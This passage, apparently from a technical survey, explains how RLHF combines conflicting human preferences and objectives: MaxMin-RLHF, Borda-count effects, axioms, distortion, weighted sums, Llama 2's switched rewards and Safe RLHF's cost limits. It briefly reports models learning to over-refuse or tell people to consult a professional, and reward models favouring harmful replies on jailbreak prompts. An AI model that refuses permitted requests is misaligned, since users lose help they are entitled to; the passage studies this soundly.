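| One reward, groups 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

With a 10 to 1 split, the single-reward policy did worse than the original model by the minority's standard in all three cases. MaxMin-RLHF scored 10 to 15 points higher than the single-reward policy by that standard. By the majority's standard, MaxMin-RLHF was never more than about 1 point behind the best single-reward policy. With only 50 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so small differences mean little.

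It is odd that one policy improved by the standards of both people who want friendly answers and people who want unfriendly ones. The original model could probably be improved in ways that both groups valued. If so, we can learn little from the experiment about how much the majority loses once no such improvements remain, as in the invented example.

The method also depends on finding the groups. In these experiments, the sorting step placed every annotator correctly after four rounds, but the researchers had created exactly two groups, told the algorithm to look for two, and used 30 training annotators from each. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had this balanced data too. If so, the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison, and MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the second group in that row is between 2 and 8 points. Nobody tested whether the sorting would find a minority of one in eleven. Sorting also requires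 several comparisons that can be traced to the same annotator. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that people cannot be clustered if the data contains only one anonymous comparison from each.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the person's group, the date, a lapse of attention, and the objective the annotator had in mind.

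They describe a company that trains a chatbot to advise American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students gain 1 unit of benefit from essay advice and nothing from information about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units from the grant information and nothing from the essay advice. The average benefit is 2 units for the grant information and 0.8 for the essay advice. But if each student picks the answer more useful to them, essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores it about 1.4 higher.

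More data would not help. If the grant information were worth only 2 units to the low-income students, its average benefit would fall to 0.4 and the essay advice would then be better on average, but every student would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

They also prove what the reward model learns instead. If the compared pairs are random and the reward model is flexible enough to give any answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others. This follows from the condition for the best fit. Ignoring a small penalty on large rewards, the loss is lowest when, for every answer a,

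Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where p(a, b) is the share of people who pick a over b. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a when it meets each answer once, and the right side is the number the data contains. Since the left side rises with r(a), an answer with more wins must get a higher reward. The formula has no place for how much anyone gains from an answer.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although A would beat either of the others in a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that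 RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

B's win depends on C, an answer that nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, the reward model would put A ahead, though some people would call B the better choice because nobody ranks it last. A's supporters could also get their way by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. A would then have the highest average, at 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive to lie in RLHF generally.

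Ranking by average benefit gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to them could be dangerous. The same concern applies to MaxMin-RLHF, which would protect a small group with harmful preferences as much as it would protect low-income students.

They propose having the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where hidden context matters. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without indicating which objective each label was for. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected that context was missing.

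They also checked how often reward models scored a harmful reply higher than a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so on 25.1% of the prompts. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Like MaxMin-RLHF, this method gives most weight to the least favourable judgement, but nobody has to identify the groups.

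### Answers that everyone prefers can still score lower

Social choice theorists often judge voting rules by axioms, which are minimum standards that a fair rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality** requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher reward.
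- **Pairwise majority consistency** requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to represent that ranking, the rewards follow it.

The Borda count meets the first standard but not the second. Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both standards when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. It is surprising that it can violate Pareto optimality, because every standard voting method satisfies that standard.

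A small version of their counterexample shows how it happens. Each answer has two features, x and y. Three quarters of the annotators like both features equally, and the rest care only about having less x. Answer A has features (2, 1), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 0), so the majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A. Answer D has slightly less x than C and slightly more y. The increase in y is one and a half times the decrease in x, so everyone prefers D to C.

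If D is close enough to C, the reward fitted to all the comparisons is about 0.58x + 0.24y. For each unit of x that D gives up, it loses 0.58 and gains only 0.36 from the extra y, so D scores lower than C. The disputed comparisons between distant answers largely determine the two weights. D and C are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure in a similar way. Disagreement keeps the fitted rewards from growing large, so the reward model has to trade off some comparisons against others. Comparisons that are frequent or between very different answers have the most influence on this trade-off. The paper shows that Pareto optimality can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of fixed width. For linear rewards,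 under suitable assumptions, Pareto optimality holds if the compared pairs differ equally often in every direction and by equal amounts, but majority consistency can still fail.

How much this matters in practice is uncertain, because large reward models are far more flexible than those in these proofs and a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. A reply could then get a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic. Ge and colleagues constructed an alternative rule that satisfies both axioms. It favours answers that win the most majority votes against other answers, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. They presented it as a theoretical result and didn't claim that it trains better models.

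### How much average benefit pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure how much people lose when a rule goes wrong, whereas axioms can only show that it does. Their measure, called distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the trained policy's average benefit. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost.

Gölz and colleagues model each person's benefit from an answer as a number between 0 and 1, and assume people choose between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula. A number k sets how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more (the paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty). With k = 5, someone who gains 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better answer 99.3% of the time.

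Unlike in the Pell Grant example, people's choices now contain some information about how much they care, but not enough. Suppose 4.8% of people gain 1 from a particular answer and nothing from any other, while everyone else gains nothing from that answer and 0.02 from each of the others. With k = 5, the 4.8% almost always pick that answer, and everyone else leans very slightly against it. The two effects cancel, so every comparison comes out 50–50 and the pooled data can't be used to tell that answer from the others, even though its average benefit is about 2.5 times that of any other.

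Gölz and colleagues show that if each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below this level, roughly k/2. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst-case distortion is between about k and a multiple of k². If there is a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k.

In the exponential case, one answer is popular with annotators but the reference model almost never gives it. Most comparisons include this answer, so the reward model fits those well and may get the order of two less popular answers wrong. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to the popular answer, so it has to choose between the other two, and the reward model's error leads it to pick the worse one.

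This can happen because annotators compare a mix of answers very different from the one the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two mixes match, as they roughly do if developers sample the compared answers from that model. They show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all these settings. It looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of the comparisons against those of any other policy within the KL limit, without giving each answer a score. But the guarantee concerns average benefit, so a minority can still do badly.

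Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication people and AI systems need to agree about many objectives. Each objective assigns a number to every possible state of a task. The participants start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs rationally until, with high probability, their estimates of every objective's value are close. The basic version assumes that they have unlimited computing power and that messages contain no errors.

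Nayebi proves that for M objectives, N participants and D possible states, a number of messages proportional to MN²D, plus a term that doesn't depend on D, is enough. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a task, D is about a million. Nayebi also reports a lower bound showing that no method can avoid the overhead of scaling to exponentially many tasks or participants. But the participants are all estimating the same objectives and differ only in their beliefs, so these results have little bearing on people who agree about the facts and want different answers.

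### Disagreement that isn't about values

The case for separate rewards is weaker if much of the disagreement is noise. The pooled rate of 0.74 in the first example could also come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 74% of the time, in which case one reward model would be right for everybody. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling ranks answers by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

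These two populations look the same in pooled data, but developers can tell them apart by asking each person more than once. If one person independently judges two equally clear pairs of this kind, their choices will match 82% of the time in the divided population and only about 62% in the uniform one. Developers therefore need to record who made each comparison and collect at least two from each person.

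Chakraborty and colleagues list poor quality control, differences in expertise and ambiguous wording among the reasons annotators disagree. MaxMin-RLHF cannot distinguish these from differences in values. If some annotators are careless in the same way, for example by always choosing the longer answer, the sorting step could give them their own reward model, and training would then protect their careless choices as it would any other group's preferences.

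Unclear instructions may also cause disagreement, since the language models that judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec often disagreed while applying the same document. But those judges were not people, so we can't tell from their disagreements how much human disagreement better instructions would remove.

When the missing information is about the user, developers may not need to choose between groups. If the admissions chatbot knows a student's family income, one reward model can favour grant information for some students and essay advice for others. A schoolchild and a PhD student can also get different explanations if the prompt makes clear who is asking. The parent and the chemistry teacher in the earlier example are harder to satisfy with one shared answer, because they can know everything about each other's situation and still disagree about how much safety matters.

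## A worked example: which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Suppose the chemistry teacher and the parent accept the same scores for the three answers about cleaning products and differ only over how much safety matters. Letting each of them set the weights settles the disagreement only if every answer that someone might reasonably want wins under some choice of weights. The partial answer does not win under any choice of weights.

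The full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the refusal scores 0 and 1, and the partial answer scores 0.4 on both. For any weights that sum to 1, either the full answer or the refusal has a weighted score of at least 0.5, so the partial answer loses even if the teacher and the parent would both have chosen it. If the partial answer improved to 0.6 on both objectives, it would win whenever the weight w on helpfulness is between 0.4 and 0.6.

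### Dents in the front

A graph with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other shows why. All the points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The score rises as this line slides outwards, so the best answer is the last one it touches. A partial answer at (0.4, 0.4) lies below the straight line that joins the full answer to the refusal, so the sliding line always touches one of those two last, whatever its slope. If the partial answer is at (0.6, 0.6), it lies above the line joining them, and the sliding line touches it last for some slopes.

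In general, a weighted sum can recover only the Pareto-optimal points on the convex hull (*Divide and Learn*, 2026). The convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

This matters most when developers use a weighted sum to choose individual answers, for example to select training data. A second problem, described in *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that very different answers can have the same weighted score. With equal weights, the full recipe and the refusal both score 0.5, so a model trained on the top-scoring answers would learn from examples that contradict each other.

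Gu and colleagues represent a user's preference as a direction instead. They draw a ray from the ideal point, which has the best available score on every objective, through a compromise point that depends on the weights. They then fine-tune the model on high-quality answers that lie close to the ray. In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1), and equal weights put the compromise point at (0.5, 0.5). The ray then passes through the partial answer, which remains the closest of the three answers to the ray as the weight on helpfulness varies between about 0.27 and 0.73. The method did better than five others on two alignment tasks, but it also filters the data and adds a second round of training, so the improvement may not come entirely from using a direction.

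### Policies that mix answers

A good reply is that a policy can mix answers. If it gives the three answers with probabilities p, q and s, its average scores are (p + 0.4s, q + 0.4s). As the probabilities vary, these averages fill the triangle whose corners are the three answers, so the set of reachable scores has no dents. The even mixture of full answers and refusals averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the partial answer on both scores, so by this measure the weighted sum correctly excludes the partial answer.

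Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for tasks with many steps, where each choice affects what the agent faces later. They showed that the achievable averages form a convex set, meaning one without dents, as long as the agent can randomize its choices. Every Pareto-optimal trade-off then maximises the weighted sum for some weights. For more than a decade, researchers had thought that these averages could form irregular shapes, which was the main reason for believing that weighted sums were inadequate. The 2021 objection that weights cannot reach the parts of a front that curve inwards is still correct, but the front has no such parts when policies can be randomized. The objection does apply to deterministic policies, for which Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show that a weighted sum can miss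 some optimal trade-offs.

However, training won't necessarily find a trade-off just because it maximises the weighted sum. In the example, it is best always to give the recipe if w is above 0.5 and always to refuse if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of recipes and refusals ties, and training could end at any of them. No weight makes 70% recipes better than every other mixture. Lu and colleagues show that almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the set, and that a tiny numerical error is enough to make the few exceptions lead to a corner too.

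The proof also assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the designer can choose any policy that depends only on the current situation. A neural network can represent only some of those policies. Averaging the parameters of a model that explains and a model that refuses need not produce a model that does each half the time, so the set of averages that a network can reach may still have dents. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best policy that the network could represent. As Lu and colleagues note, most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies. Even a language model that learned a mixture would stop mixing if the developer set it to always give its most probable answer.

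Dents matter only when the objectives trade off, and in practice they sometimes don't. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent, with several objectives at once. Its scoring method can find trade-offs that lie in dents, but there were few to find on the benchmarks tested. One front contained two harnesses early in the search, but by the end a single harness was best on both objectives.

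### Good averages and good answers

The policy that averages (0.5, 0.5) never gives anyone an answer with that score. Each household that receives a recipe gets an answer that scores 0 on safety, and the average does not help the parent who wanted a warning.

In *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize comparing policies by their averages alone. They extend Pareto optimality to the whole distribution of results, citing autonomous driving as a case where the distribution matters.

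Replacing the weighted sum with another formula doesn't help unless the formula applies to individual answers. Suppose developers care about the lower of the two scores. They could average each objective first and then take the lower average, or they could take the lower score for each answer and then average. The two procedures rank the policies in opposite orders:

| Policy | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower scores |
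|---|---|---|
| Always the partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Half recipes, half refusals | 0.5 | 0 |

Averaging each objective over prompts and then taking the weighted sum gives the same result as taking the weighted sum on each prompt and then averaging. So, leaving aside the KL penalty, the best policy maximises the weighted sum on each prompt separately. If a compromise lies in a dent, another response to the same prompt has a higher weighted sum, and averaging over more prompts doesn't change that.

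*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough to maximize a formula that scores the averages on K objectives, provided the score rises whenever one average improves and the others stay the same. With one prompt and two objectives, that means a mixture of at most two answers, which in the example are the recipe and the refusal.

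### What the KL penalty changes

So far the KL penalty has played no part, and including it changes the result. Write R(y) for the weighted sum of an answer's rewards. For one prompt, the policy π should maximise

Σ_y π(y) · [ R(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The solution has the same form as with a single reward. To see why it is the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Substituting this for R(y) turns the quantity to maximise into

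β · log Z − β · Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the best policy is π*. Zhou and colleagues use the same solution to derive MODPO.

With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 0.1, the probabilities are proportional to e^5, e^5 and e^4, or about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The model still gives the partial answer sometimes, but less often than before training. The table shows the results for other penalties and for a slightly higher weight on helpfulness.

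| Weight on helpfulness | β | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 0.002% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The penalty makes the policy change gradually with the weights instead of jumping from one corner to another. Lu and colleagues similarly recommend adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, and prove that each choice of weights then has a single best result, which shifts smoothly as the weights change. When the reference model gives all answers equally often, the KL penalty is the same as their bonus apart from a constant. In four simulated robot tasks, their method did better than earlier weighted-sum algorithms. In one of the tasks, performance fell when the bonus was too large, because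 the agent was then optimizing a noticeably different problem.

The result depends on the reference model as well as the weights. If the reference model gave the partial answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, then after training with equal weights and β = 0.1, the model would still give the partial answer about 60% of the time. A trained assistant may therefore give sensible compromises because the reference model already did, even though the weighted reward scores them lower than the alternatives.

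### Equal weights and unequal influence

The example scored both objectives from 0 to 1, but real reward models have no common scale. Suppose helpfulness scores typically vary by 2 points around their average and safety scores by 0.5. With equal weights, a typical difference in helpfulness then moves the total four times as far as one in safety. If the two rewards are unrelated, the total has a correlation of 0.97 with helpfulness and only 0.24 with safety. An answer 2 points above average on helpfulness and 1.5 points below on safety still scores above average overall, even though its safety score is below average by three times the typical variation. To give both objectives the same influence, developers would need weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety.

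Careless labelling also reduces an objective's influence, because the scale of a Bradley-Terry reward reflects how reliably people choose. If the people comparing answers for safety are careless, their choices move closer to 50–50, the fitted reward differences shrink, and safety counts for less in the sum. The overall scale matters too, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

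Recent work treats this as a routine problem, usually solved by subtracting each reward's average and dividing by its standard deviation before adding. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalizes two bonus rewards this way, then adds each to the main reward with a weight of 0.1. For image generators, *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that the most variable reward dominates a plain weighted sum and that the weights are extremely hard to tune. Training on either of its two rewards alone made the other worse, but training on both, with each normalized separately, improved both. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) divides each reward by a scale learned from past scores, without subtracting its average.

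*Two is better than one* (2026) provides the clearest measurement. It combines a reward for agreeing with other sampled answers and a reward for the model's own certainty. When the researchers added the two rewards before normalizing, the certainty reward contributed about ten times as much to the updates as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell.

Normalizing can also amplify noise, because it gives every reward the same spread, even one that barely varies. In a batch of ordinary cooking questions, the safety scores might differ by only 0.01, mostly from noise in the reward model. Dividing by the standard deviation would make these differences count as much as the difference between a poison recipe and a refusal does in another batch. Equal spread is a reasonable default, but someone still has to decide how much each objective should matter.

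### Rewarding answers that are good at everything

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a different question. Instead of asking how to weight helpfulness and harmlessness, they ask how likely an answer is to be good on both. They count an answer as good on an objective if people would prefer it to some reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). If the judgements on the different objectives are independent, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the reward for training is

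u = Σ_i log σ( r_i − r_i,ref )

Each term rises almost as fast as the original reward well below the reference, but soon flattens out above it. An answer that already beats the reference 99% of the time gains almost nothing by reaching 99.9%, but with the untransformed reward and β = 1, the same improvement would multiply its odds by 10.

Wang and colleagues give an example with two answers. The first beats the reference 90% of the time on each objective. The second beats it 45% of the time on one objective and 99% on the other. The sums of their original rewards are exactly equal, because the second answer's very high score on one objective makes up for its poor score on the other. With the new reward, their probabilities of being good on both objectives are 0.81 and about 0.45, so training with β = 1 favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

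The method doesn't always favor a compromise. If the scores for the cleaning-product answers are treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, with the partial answer as the reference, the full answer beats the partial one 65% of the time on helpfulness and 40% on safety, giving a product of 0.26. The partial answer ties with itself and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it narrowly loses. If every difference in reward were twice as large, the full answer's product would fall to 0.24 and the partial answer would win, because the flattening only has an effect when the differences are large enough.

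To test the method, Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For comparison, they tried ordinary weighted sums with nine weights and kept the best. An answer counted as a win only if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both objectives.

Answers produced with the transformed reward won more often than those produced with the weighted sum, both in RLHF and when the researchers sampled up to 191 answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Each answer's two scores were also closer together. In RLHF, the advantage was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model, where the weighted sum led to over-optimization. In separate tests on a single objective, the transformed reward produced fewer answers that told people to consult a professional, the habit that Bai and colleagues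 had noticed in 2022.

This test suits the method because it counts what the new reward was designed to increase. Someone who would accept a large loss of helpfulness for a small gain in safety might judge the results differently. The advantage that remains when the policy stays close to the starting model is better evidence that the balancing itself works, because over-optimization has little effect there.

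Wang and colleagues add the transformed rewards without weights, but they still have to choose the reference answers, and these act much like weights. A lower reference for safety makes the safety reward flatten out sooner, so training concentrates on helpfulness. In RLHF, they set the reference for helpfulness at the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers because the best weighted sum had put slightly more weight on helpfulness.

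The independence assumption can fail when people disagree for a shared reason. If half of the annotators think an answer is good on both objectives and the other half think it is good on neither, the true probability of being good on both is 50%, but multiplying the separate probabilities gives 25%.

### Measuring the largest shortfall

Tchebycheff scalarization is an older alternative from the study of multi-objective optimization. It starts from the best achievable score on each objective and measures how far a policy falls short of it. Qiu and colleagues define the quantity to minimise as

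max_i w_i · ( V_i* + ι − V_i )

where V_i is the policy's average score on objective i, V_i* is the best average that any policy achieves on it, and ι is a tiny positive constant. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts. The points with equal scores form a line with a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can fit into a dent.

This formula, applied to single answers with equal weights and ignoring ι, gives the recipe and the refusal a shortfall of 0.5 each and the partial answer 0.3. The partial answer wins for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625. Qiu and colleagues' definition applies the formula to averages, which at equal weights gives the half-and-half policy a shortfall of only 0.25, so the mixture wins again.

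The method does offer control over averages. On the straight front between recipes and refusals, the best policy gives the recipe with probability equal to the weight on helpfulness, so a weight of 0.7 produces 70% recipes. No weighted sum could express this request. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a similar two-action example, and prove that the method can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, including deterministic ones. However, their training algorithms cover only randomized policies, and they leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question.

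Several practical difficulties help explain why weighted sums remain common. Developers don't know the best achievable scores in advance, so *GraphAllocBench* (2026) uses an estimate that it updates during training. The maximum has sharp corners, which make it hard to optimize directly, and both *GraphAllocBench* and Qiu and colleagues study a smoothed version. Standard reinforcement learning also relies on rewards that add up from step to step, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) notes that non-linear formulas break this property. This matters less for an assistant that is scored once, at the end of an answer. Shortfalls also have the same units as the rewards, so the problem of scale remains.

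Developers who don't know what weights people want can train a set of policies together and let people choose among them. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, do this by maximising the policies' joint hypervolume. For two policies and two objectives, the hypervolume is the total area of two rectangles, each stretching from the reference point (0, 0) to one policy's scores, minus their overlap. Maximising it favours policies that score well and differ from each other. Training each policy separately on a weighted sum doesn't reward such differences, and Mukherjee and colleagues warn that it can produce similar policies even when the weights are different.

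The exact calculation considers every combination of policies, so the amount of computation roughly doubles with each policy added. Mukherjee and colleagues normally train five policies, which share most of one network and have separate output layers. They report better fronts than the methods they compared against. However, the scores they maximise are based on how probable each policy makes high-reward answers in a fixed dataset, not on the average reward of the answers it generates.

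If developers used average rewards in the cleaning-product example, the best pair would be one policy that gives the recipe a third of the time and one that gives it two thirds. The pair covers an area of one third, compared with a quarter for the half-and-half policy alone.

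## Llama 2, Safe RLHF and safe-completions: combining helpfulness and safety without a weighted sum

Tchebycheff scalarization and hypervolume maximization are still mainly research tools. Three teams that trained chat models avoided fixed weights in simpler ways. Meta switched between a helpfulness score and a safety score, researchers at Peking University set a limit on harm, and OpenAI multiplied the two scores.

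### Llama 2: switching between two scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its second family of open models, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It cited Anthropic's 2022 finding that the two objectives sometimes conflict. It also reasoned that a single reward model would have to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones as well as pick the better answer.

Each of Llama 2's reward models did best on its own kind of comparison. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 62.8% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. Anthropic's single-objective reward models had fallen below chance on the other kind of comparison, but Meta's did not, probably because Meta mixed the data. The helpfulness model also learned from safety comparisons, and a tenth of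 the safety model's data concerned helpfulness.

During reinforcement learning, the reward for answer y to prompt x was

R(x, y) = R_s(x, y) if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or if R_s(x, y) < 0.15

R(x, y) = R_h(x, y) otherwise

where R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta then rescaled the result, which doesn't change the order of the answers, and subtracted a KL penalty.

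For the question about poisonous gases, the winning response depends on whether the prompt is tagged. Meta would probably have tagged a prompt like this, in which case only safety counts and the refusal wins with a reward of 1. Without the tag, the full answer gets a reward of 0 because its safety score of 0 is below the threshold. The refusal and the partial answer pass the threshold, so their rewards are their helpfulness scores of 0 and 0.4, and the partial answer wins.

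The threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, the unsafe answers it missed would be scored on helpfulness alone, and the details that make an answer dangerous may well raise that score.

The rule can also compare one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, which is higher than the reward for a perfectly safe refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Developers who condition one reward on another don't need a weight, but they still have to choose a threshold and decide which prompts to tag.

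### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treat harm as a quantity to keep below a limit. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or invasion of privacy. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness judgements and 67% of the safety judgements. When asked for a single overall preference instead, they agreed on 62%.

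The helpfulness rankings served to train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together served to train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings alone can't fix the zero point of a score, but the labels can. For each answer, the training loss includes the term

−log σ( s · C(x, y) )

where s is +1 if the answer is harmful and −1 if it is safe. This pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it. It is the Bradley-Terry formula for a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary.

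Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a limit on every answer:

maximise the average of R(x, y), with C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

In the cleaning-product example, suppose the limit is a safety score of at least 0.4. This excludes the full answer, and the partial answer wins because it is more helpful than the refusal. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every answer that a model might give, so Dai and colleagues replaced this limit with one on the average:

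average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

The margin d makes the limit stricter. It was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the two later rounds.

Limiting only the average changes which policy is best. A policy that gives the recipe 60% of the time and otherwise refuses has an average safety of 0.4, so it meets the limit. Its average helpfulness is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the partial answer. Raising the required average to 0.7 reduces the share of recipes to 30%, and they disappear only when the required average is 1.

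The average also covers all prompts, so very safe answers to some questions can make up for harmful answers to others. With a margin of 3, for example, a fifth of the answers could have a cost of 5 if the rest had a cost of −5.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for optimization under constraints. Write J_R for the average reward and J_C for the average cost plus the margin. Training looks for

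min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C

For any given λ, the best policy maximises the average of R − λC, which is a weighted sum after all. The difference is that developers choose the limit and training finds the weight. After each update to the policy, λ changes by the rule

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · J_C

where α sets the speed. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is safer than it needs to be.

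In the cleaning-product example, a multiplier of λ gives the recipe a combined score of 1 and the refusal a combined score of λ. As with fixed weights, the best policy without a KL penalty jumps, here from only recipes to only refusals when λ passes 1. Neither policy has an average safety of 0.4, so λ would keep rising and falling around 1, and the policy would swing between recipes and refusals.

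A KL penalty softens these swings. Dai and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ, so the two weights add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three answers a third of the time and the overall penalty is 0.1. The policy then meets the limit exactly when λ is about 0.92, and it gives 51% recipes, 34% refusals and 15% partial answers. If the penalty is only 0.01, even a small overshoot in λ has a large effect. Raising λ from 0.95 to 1.05 cuts the share of recipes from 93% to 8%.

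Overshooting is likely because λ responds late. Dai and colleagues estimate the policy's cost with a moving average, which still includes answers from earlier versions of the policy. When the policy becomes safe enough, the average stays too high for a while and λ keeps rising. By the time the average shows the improvement, the policy may be refusing too much, and the same delay then keeps λ falling for too long.

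The size of each step also grows with λ. In the later rounds α was 0.04, so if the average cost was 2 above the limit, one update would raise λ by 8% when λ was 1 and by 49% when λ was 5. A smaller α would reduce the overshoot, but a harmful policy would take longer to correct.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round, they collected answers from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses.

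Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. When human judges compared the two models' answers, the final model's Elo score was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

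Dai and colleagues report that by the third round the model was already safe enough, so training mostly maintained its harmlessness. This is an advantage over Anthropic's 2022 training, which kept rewarding harmlessness after the policy had learned to refuse. Some harmful answers remained, but the method permits this because it limits only the average cost.

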